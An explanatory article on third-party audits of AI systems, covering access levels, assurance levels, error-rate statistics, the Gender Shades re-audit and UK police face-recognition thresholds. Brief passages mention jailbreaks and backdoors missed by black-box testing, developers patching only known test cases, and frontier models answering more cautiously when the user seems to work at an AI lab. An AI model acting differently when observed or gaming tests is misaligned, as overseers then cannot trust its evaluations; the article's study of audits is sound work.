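# Third-party audits of AI systems and their effect on release and deployment decisions

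## What a third-party audit is and how it can change a product

A third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test or review of the product, or of its developer's safety claims, by a person or organization that neither built nor bought the product. University researchers, charities, journalists, specialist evaluation firms and government institutes carry out these audits. Some work with the developer's help and see models before the public does, while others open an ordinary account and test what any customer can use.

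Either the developer or the deployer of a system may act on an audit's result. The developer makes the system and decides whether, when, to whom and with what limits to release it. The deployer, such as a hospital or a police force, uses the system and can change or end that use. Auditors can seldom order either of them to do anything, so whether a finding changes a product depends on how much the audit can prove and on who else has the power and a reason to act.

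### Who counts as a third party

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that usually compares its object with existing standards. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) classifies audits of algorithms by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited, a convention that predates AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone working for that party, examines them, as when a public agency checks face recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the examination, usually against fixed standards. The paper's examples include the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its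 entry into Myanmar.

Sources disagree on whether to call that example a third-party audit, because Facebook engaged the auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European AI rules, classes the developer's contractors as second-party auditors and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract. *FLARE-AI* (2026), on the reporting of AI flaws, makes the same distinction. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired outsider "external" and an unhired one "third-party". Raji and colleagues add that journalists, academics and charities who test a product uninvited do not conventionally count as auditors, although they have produced some of the most striking findings.

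If the term "third-party audit" covers the work of both paid evaluators and uninvited journalists, it doesn't indicate how independent an audit was. Judging that requires knowing who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication.

Internal testing, benchmarks and certification are related to audits but differ from them. Developers who test their own systems often use the same methods as outsiders, but they choose what to measure and what to publish. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can run to get a numerical score. An auditor may use benchmarks but still has to judge whether the score supports a particular claim. Certification adds a formal declaration that a product meets a standard. For example, under the European Union's AI Act, organisations known as notified bodies check certain high-risk systems before sale. Most AI audits have no such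 formal effect. UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports Remediation and Reassessment* limits its findings to the version and configuration tested, and disclaims any certification or endorsement.

Audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mix two activities. Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, argues that people should keep them apart. One is producing facts, as when the non-profit METR or Britain's AI Security Institute tests a model for dangerous abilities. The other is judging evidence that the developer supplies. He also singles out reports whose conclusions rest on undisclosed facts, along the lines of "based on private facts, things look ok". Readers have to trust the auditor because they cannot check such a conclusion.

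### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary user does. This access suits an auditor who wants to show that a fault exists. Cen and Alur point out that a bad answer can be attributed unambiguously to the system, whatever its inner workings. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit. Outsiders may still struggle to get it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* describes companies that block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws.

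Showing that a fault is absent is much harder than showing that one is present, because there are too many possible inputs to try. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that black-box methods miss jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a safeguard) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). These methods also don't let the auditor separate a model from the filters around it. If a system refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the model might lack the knowledge, or a filter might have caught the question.

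Everything beyond the ordinary user's view is non-public access, and it comes in several depths:

- **Grey-box access** opens some of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words. An auditor can then estimate how likely an answer is without sampling thousands of replies.
- **White-box access** opens all of them, including the weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. An auditor can search methodically for inputs that break the system, or train it further to bring out dormant abilities.
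- **Outside-the-box access**, a term from Casper and colleagues, covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. With these an auditor can trace a fault to its source and judge whether the internal tests were sound.

Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access to the development process, while Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, in which auditors can only query a system and see its outputs. They disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because the access an audit needs depends on what it is trying to show. Outputs may be enough to show that a hiring tool treats two groups differently, but they are not enough to rule out a dangerous ability before release.

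Evaluators also need enough time with a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed.

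Access includes people as well as documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless as none if the auditor cannot question staff. The same article reports a problem that access to documents cannot solve. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce found that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and answer more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI company.

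### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines access, time and independence in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level shows how much still depends on trusting the company.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that departs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
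| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, extensive documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
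| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits differ in what the auditor can attest to. In one example, an AAL-1 auditor reports that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor reports that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Only the AAL-2 statement gives outsiders independent evidence about the release decision.

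The scale also guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which a true finding about one part is mistaken for a finding about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly clear a company's flagship chatbot while a version built for one large customer runs with weaker safeguards, or the company might loosen a filter the week after the audit.

A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 within months. It estimated that AAL-3 would be achievable in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, with "very high uncertainty" about the costs. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Practice has moved slowly since then. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, most outside evaluators still had no access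 to developers' live internal systems.

### How a low error rate can hide a high one

Many audits of narrower products mainly count mistakes. The error rate is the share of cases a system gets wrong. A false positive occurs when the system detects something that isn't there, and a false negative occurs when it misses something that is. The error gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups the system serves.

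A hypothetical product scores photographs of skin from 0 to 100 and refers patients who score 50 or above to a doctor. An auditor tests it on 10,000 patients, 9,500 from a large group and 500 from a small one. A tenth of each group is ill. The software makes 274 mistakes, an error rate of 2.7%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but the rate is 2.2% in the large group and 13% in the small one, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. The gap is wider among ill patients, of whom the software misses 4% in the large group and 40% in the small one.

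The score that triggers a referral is the decision threshold, and moving it trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Ill patients missed: large group (of 950) | Ill patients missed: small group (of 50) | False alarms: large group (of 8,550) | False alarms: small group (of 450) | Overall error rate | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 (2%) | 10 (20%) | 684 (8%) | 90 (20%) | 8.0% | 12.6 points |
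| 50 | 38 (4%) | 20 (40%) | 171 (2%) | 45 (10%) | 2.7% | 10.8 points |
| 70 | 114 (12%) | 30 (60%) | 57 (0.7%) | 9 (2%) | 2.1% | 6.0 points |

Suppose the vendor responds to the audit by raising the threshold to 70. The overall error rate falls and the error gap nearly halves, but the software misses 144 ill patients instead of 58. An auditor who reports only the overall rate or only the gap would record this as progress. Audits that break results down by group, as the Gender Shades study of face recognition did, also need to report the type of error.

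Small groups also create a sampling problem. Twenty misses among 50 ill patients are compatible with a true miss rate from about 28% to 54%. If the auditor had tested only 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the small group would have included five ill people, far too few to support a conclusion. An auditor may therefore deliberately recruit more people from a small group than its share of the population would provide.

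An audit can fail a compliant product or pass a faulty one. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the product complies with the law, and decides how strong the evidence must be to overturn it. Requiring stronger evidence protects compliant products but lets more faulty ones through. The presumption also determines who carries the burden of proof. For a frontier model, a false negative means that a dangerous ability went unnoticed before release, which is a reason to put the burden on the developer of such a model.

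### What a company can do with a finding

The vendor of the skin software has seven broad choices, which run roughly from leaving the product alone to removing it:

1. **Dispute.** It contests the method, or objects that the auditor tested an old version.
2. **Silence.** It makes no public reply.
3. **Documentation change.** It warns buyers of the higher miss rate in the small group. The software stays the same, though buyers may use it differently.
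4. **Technical fix.** It retrains the software or changes the threshold.
5. **Restricted use.** It limits who may use the product, or for which patients.
6. **Delay.** It holds back a release until it has dealt with the problem, an option that exists only before launch.
7. **Withdrawal.** It takes the product off the market.

A company is right to dispute a bad audit, and a technical fix may not solve the problem an audit finds. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases and leave the flaw in place. Companies can also use an audit as advertising. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a face recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's method while legal objections to how it had collected its photographs went unanswered.

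A company may fix a fault without announcing it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an audit finding had an effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* therefore counts a response only when the company publicly attributes a specific mitigation, such as a model change or an access restriction, to the finding. Most of the serious findings in its sample had no proportionate response of that kind. This measure misses private repairs, but it doesn't require guessing at a company's motives.

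### Four routes from finding to response

**Reputation and competition.** A published finding can embarrass a company, especially when it ranks the company against its rivals. Buck argues that such comparisons suit an auditor who wants to press companies to behave better, but make companies less willing to share private information. Brundage and colleagues stress that without credible audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost.

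**Buyers.** A hospital can refuse to renew a contract, and a government can require an audit before it buys a system. An insurer can charge more to cover an unaudited system or refuse to cover it. Buyers rely on outside audits because they can seldom audit a system themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that companies using AI need to test it in their own setting but rarely get the information they need from the developer.

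A statute may require a company to commission an audit, publish it, or fix the problems it finds, and these are separate duties. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An annual audit alone does not stop a release. Regulators and courts can compel a company to act, and an audit the company did not invite can give them evidence. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations with contributing to several successful lawsuits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed audit rules could protect AI companies more than the public.

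Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out when they will hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development or deployment in the policies it compared. An outside auditor's finding could trigger such a condition, but company staff usually decide whether it does. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal teams' work in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide.

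A White House agreement from December 2026 changes little about this route. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### Showing that the audit made the difference

A company that changes a product after an audit may have planned the change anyway. Four kinds of evidence help to tell.

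Timing is the easiest evidence to check when judging whether an audit caused a change. A change made before the audit cannot be a response to its findings, and one made within days afterward suggests that the audit prompted it. The relevant date is when the developer learned of the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the auditor tells the developer privately, allows a fixed time to respond and only then publishes, so a response may appear before the report does. Timing also doesn't capture deterrence, because a developer who expects an audit may fix the product before anyone tests it.

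Comparison with unaudited products gives stronger evidence. Suppose the skin software's miss rate in the small group falls from 40% to 16% in the year after the audit, while similar unaudited products fall from 38% to 30%. The audited product improved by 24 percentage points and the others by 8, which leaves 16 points that the audit might explain. This estimate may be too high, because auditors tend to pick products with obvious faults, which have the most room to improve. It may also be too low, because rival vendors may read the report and fix their own software.

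A company's own statement that an audit led it to change a product is direct evidence, since its staff know why they acted. But a company may credit an audit to look responsive, or avoid mentioning one for fear of admitting liability. Its statement is most useful when it identifies the audit finding and describes the change precisely enough for someone to repeat the test.

The last step is to look for other possible causes of the change, such as a lawsuit, a new statute, a press scandal, a lost customer, or a new version already on the schedule. Some of these may be effects of the audit. If a newspaper reports the skin software's miss rate, a hospital cancels its contract and the vendor then retrains the model, the cancellation is the immediate cause of the retraining, but the audit led to the cancellation. If the vendor had scheduled the retraining six months earlier, the audit may have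 affected only the press release.

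## Face recognition: published error rates, corrected products and halted police sales

Between 2018 and 2020, companies whose face analysis software often mistook darker-skinned women for men released corrected versions after outside tests. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to the American police or promised not to start. Audits largely explain the corrections but only partly explain the limits on police sales. In a later British case, police chiefs tightened their software's settings after learning that it was biased, then loosened them a month later because it was producing fewer suspects.

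The software in these cases does three jobs. Gender classification labels a face "male" or "female". Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification searches a large collection for the face in one photograph, and police use it to find out who a suspect is. The best-known audit tested gender classification, while the argument over police sales was mostly about identification.

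### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The companies sold their classifiers through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's program send in a photograph and get back a label. The auditors used the APIs as any customer would, so they had only black-box access, but they could test the classifiers directly rather than through an app.

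"Gender Shades" used a new set of photographs because existing sets contained too few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government had released as geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of 500 people, or about 22. A classifier could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations are towards the dark or light end of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were easy for software to analyse because most sitters face the camera in decent light, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

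The auditors labelled people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. Three annotators, including both auditors, rated each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive labels. The auditors then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", which reduces the effect of labels that are off by one step. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products did.

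In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three classifiers. The share of each group that each classifier got wrong was as follows:

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

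Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Results broken down only by gender or only by skin type would have understated the error rate for this group. IBM's system misclassified 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, well below its error rate for darker-skinned women.

The photographs may have caused some of the gap. Nearly all the darker-skinned women sat in African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. To check, the auditors looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. The classifiers misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of darker-skinned women there, and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men. Only 91 of the 437 South African members had lighter skin, which limits the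 check, but the result makes picture quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may correlate with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the companies' training data.

The paper lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's classifier had the lowest overall error rate of those tested. The paper describes the benchmark in enough detail for others to rebuild it, so readers could check the ranking themselves.

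### Private notice, then names

The auditors sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. On 9 February 2018 *The New York Times* reported the results and linked to the full paper, which named all three. Buolamwini presented it at an academic conference on 24 February.

*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) describes this sequence as a deliberate procedure called coordinated bias disclosure, which borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws. The auditor first tells the company privately, then publishes the finding along with whatever the company has done about it. The private stage gives the company a reason to act early, since news of the fix can appear beside news of the fault. IBM did act early, and Buolamwini presented its updated results together with her own.

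Gender Shades also put pressure on vendors by naming three companies at once. Earlier audits had often kept vendors anonymous, which spared them embarrassment, or had singled out one company, which left its customers without a comparison. Gender Shades showed customers that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 14 percentage points lower than IBM's. If one of the three companies fixed its product, the other two would look worse.

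### The 2018 re-audit

On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Raji retested the three products on the same portraits and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. They had not shared the benchmark with any company between the two tests.

| Company | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Days to a new version |
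|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.71 points | 16.97% | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.52 points | 1.52% | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 4.1% | 190 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 points | 31.37% | – |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points | 22.50% | – |

IBM's 66 days end on 23 February 2018, the day before the conference talk, if counted from the private notice. IBM responded fastest of the three companies and had the widest remaining gap. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months and released their new versions within a day of each other.

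The corrections reduced total error on the benchmark by 5.7 percentage points at Microsoft, 7.7 at IBM and 8.3 at Face++. Most of the gain was among darker-skinned women. There was almost no change for lighter-skinned men, for whom the classifiers had hardly ever been wrong. A company has little reason to resist a correction that answers its critics and also improves the product for paying customers.

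### How much of the improvement came from the audit

Chance is the easiest rival explanation for IBM's improvement to rule out. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark's 1,270 people, or about 271. The usual 95% margin of error for an error rate *p* measured on *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). IBM's 2017 error rate for these women was 34.7%, with a margin of about 5.7 points, giving a range of 29% to 40%. Its 2018 rate was 16.97%, or 46 women, with a margin of about 4.5 points, giving a range of 12% to 21%. The two ranges are well apart, so chance does not explain the improvement, even though the benchmark is small.

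Small differences in error rates are less certain. Microsoft's 1.52% error rate represents errors on about four women, and a formula suited to such low counts gives a range of 0.6% to 3.7% for the true rate. These margins account only for chance. Politicians in official portraits aren't a random sample of any population, so the margins don't show how the software would perform on other people's photographs.

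Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody had measured either company's product on this benchmark in 2017. Amazon's gap in August 2018 was close to the gaps that IBM and Face++ had shown before the audit, which fits the idea that companies left out of the audit did not improve. But if Amazon's gap had been 50 points in 2017, it would have narrowed by almost 19 points without an audit, slightly more than IBM's did. Kairos had also been exposed to the audit. Its chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades, which is partly why Buolamwini and Raji chose the company.

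IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions. They and Face++ each made their largest gains on the group that the audit had singled out, within months of being notified. General progress in the field might have produced some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain why all three companies improved most on that group so soon after the audit. The case that the audit prompted the changes is strong for IBM and Microsoft. It is weaker for Face++ because it rests only on the timing and pattern of the gains. The company made little public comment in English, though it may have said more in Chinese.

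It is harder to tell whether the corrected products also improved on faces outside the benchmark. The companies didn't have the auditors' copy, but they could have assembled a similar one, because the paper named the six parliaments and the portraits were on government websites. IBM rebuilt a version for its own tests. Only a test on a new set of people would show whether a company had merely tuned its classifier to faces like these.

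Correcting the products also raised a problem of consent, which accuracy tests do not measure. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the need for more varied training data, and IBM later assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr. The photographs carried licences that allowed reuse, but the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

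### Why IBM reported 3.46% and the auditors 16.97%

When IBM released its new version, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its rebuilt benchmark. The re-audit found 16.97%, nearly five times as high. Most of the difference seems to come from which answers each side counted.

IBM's classifier returned a confidence score with each label. IBM counted only answers with confidence above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer and used the label with the higher score, as a customer who just wanted a label for each face would.

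The two methods can give very different error rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software is more than 99% confident about 200 of the 271 women and gets seven of those wrong, an error rate of 3.5%. If it gets 39 of the other 71 wrong, it has made 46 mistakes in 271, or 17%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one leaves out about a quarter of the women and most of the mistakes.

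A 99% confidence cut-off would probably have excluded many more answers about darker-skinned women than about anyone else. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women and were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people. A company may reasonably advise customers to ignore low-confidence answers, but it should then publish how many answers this excludes for each group.

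### Amazon disputes the tests

Amazon and its critics argued over the same question about cut-offs, but the stakes were higher because police forces were using Amazon's identification service, Rekognition. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning and litigating organization, used Rekognition to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the faces of all 535 members of Congress. It wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress and nearly two fifths of the false matches.

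The ACLU had used Rekognition's default threshold, a similarity score of 80%. Amazon replied that police should set it at 95% or higher, and soon afterwards recommended 99%. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, so the test did not measure how the product performs when a customer follows that advice. But the ACLU's setting was a fair test of what a police force might do, because Amazon had chosen the default and did not require police customers to change it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known police user, said in early 2019 that it did not use a threshold.

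Amazon raised further objections in January 2019, when Buolamwini and Raji published their results for its gender classifier. It argued that gender classification was a different function from identification, that the auditors had tested an outdated version, and that it had found no significant difference between ethnic groups in its own test on more than 12,000 photographs. The first objection is valid but limited, and Buolamwini and Raji themselves warn against treating a result on one task as a result on another. The second carries less weight because the old version was the one on sale at the time of the test. The third relies on figures from Amazon, the company with the most to lose from a bad result.

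In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 algorithms from a majority of the industry. NIST tested face recognition itself, which answered the complaint that gender classification was irrelevant. In verification, false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and African American women often had the highest rates. Amazon had not submitted its software for testing.

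NIST also found large differences between suppliers. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* quotes NIST as saying that some identification algorithms had demographic differences in false positives so small as to be "undetectable". Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* counts six suppliers with such algorithms, including one that the Federal Bureau of Investigation was already using. The association represents the industry and has an interest in reporting good news. But if some suppliers can avoid the problem, a police force with a biased system has either chosen badly or failed to upgrade.

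### The sales halts of June 2020

Amazon remained willing to sell face recognition to the police for more than two years after Gender Shades. It had publicly responded to the ACLU's test by arguing that a new technology should not be outlawed just because some people might abuse it.

On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against racism in policing spread across the United States. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the general face recognition market, and shut down its API. Two days later Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a federal law governed its use. Microsoft added that it had no such customers at the time.

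The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. The audits had been public for six months to two years, but three rival companies acted within four days of each other, two weeks after the killing. If error rates had been the main concern, Microsoft would have had the least reason to restrict police sales, because the re-audit had found its gender classifier almost equally accurate for every group. Yet it made the same kind of promise as Amazon, whose error gap in that test had been 20 times as wide.

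The audits still contributed by giving campaigners a specific, checkable complaint long before the protests began. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling to police, as did civil rights groups writing to Axon, a supplier of police equipment. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies. By the summer of 2020, San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had restricted government use of face recognition. In its letter to Congress announcing its exit, IBM objected mainly to mass surveillance and racial profiling, but it also called for audits of bias in AI that police use. Without the audits, protesters could still have demanded an end to police surveillance, but companies would have been less likely to choose face recognition as the first police product to give up.

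The restrictions have since gone different ways:

- **Amazon** extended its pause in May 2021 without setting an end date. Congress had passed no federal law on face recognition during the year that the company had allowed for one.
- **Microsoft** wrote its ban on use by American police into the terms of its face service. In June 2022 it also announced that it would retire the service's gender classification feature, the one that Gender Shades had tested and Microsoft had since repaired.
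- **IBM** won a £54.7 million contract in 2023 to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, with plans that included face matching for police. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, because it still offered no general-purpose face recognition and did not support mass surveillance.

All three remain company policies, which the companies can reinterpret or drop. They also did not bind other suppliers, so police forces could still buy face recognition elsewhere.

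### A stricter setting, reversed after a month

British police forces search the Police National Database with software from one of those other suppliers, the German company Cognitec. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, and a trained operator and an investigator must both check any match before police act on it.

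An error puts at risk someone who resembles the suspect and whose photograph is already in the database. That person may not know about the search until the police arrive.

The Home Office, which had procured the software, commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory's researchers recruited 401 volunteers through agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and photographed them in several ways, from custody-style portraits to selfies. They searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found, and in 3,914 it contained none, so the software should have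 returned nobody.

The results depended heavily on the match threshold, the similarity score that a photograph must reach before the software returns it:

| Threshold | Finds the right person when present | Returns a wrong person when absent: all | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
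| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a woman who wasn't in the database was about 100 times as likely to return someone if she was Black as if she was white. The ratio is imprecise because only 60 Black women and 82 white women took part and the white women's rate is barely above zero. The difference is not in doubt, since the 95% range for the Black women's rate is roughly 5% to 15%.

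Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but the software then missed 8% of the people it should have found. The miss rate was 13% for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers. The laboratory also pointed out that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrongly returned faces that ranked first. When the researchers weighted the searches to match police arrest figures, that share fell to 9%.

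Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

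At 25,000 searches a month, that drop means about 3,500 searches return a possible match instead of 14,000. The size of the drop doesn't show how much policing lost, because it doesn't measure how many of the missing matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7% of correct matches. Either most of the matches police lost were false, which would be a reason to keep the stricter setting, or real crime-scene pictures are so much worse than the volunteers' photographs that correct matches also score low and disappear, which would be a reason against it. To find out which, someone would have to follow a sample of the lost matches through to the end of the investigation.

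Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* reports that, at the police's setting, searches find a person who is in the database over 99% of the time. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at a threshold of about 0.80 or below. If the two figures measure the same thing, police were searching at thresholds where the rate of false matches for Black women was at least 9.9%. The *Summary* described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

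### Who could have kept the stricter setting

Few people outside the police and the Home Office could object to the reversal, because few knew about it. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a written answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it on 4 December 2025, more than a year after the council had gone back to the looser setting. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Journalists revealed the reversal within days of the report's publication.

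The police, who wanted the leads, chose between the two settings themselves. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on the council's behalf, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. In the Gender Shades case, improving performance for darker-skinned women also improved the product. Here the quick remedy gave the police fewer leads, and the people it protected were not customers and had no vote in the decision.

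Updating the software might have avoided the trade-off. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database was running an old version, and that Cognitec had reduced the bias in later ones. The Home Office instead chose to replace the software with Idemia's algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory found could run at settings with no statistically significant bias. In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new system to become operational in 2026. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gave 2027 as the date when forces could begin to adopt it.

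Meanwhile the safeguard was human checking, and the evidence on it is discouraging. The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*'s account of the inspectors' report, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found users searching with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, which makes reliable matches less likely. Police forces had told the council in late 2025 that they knew of no wrongful arrests from the database searches, but a force is less likely to notice a wrongful arrest if its investigators treat a match as proof.

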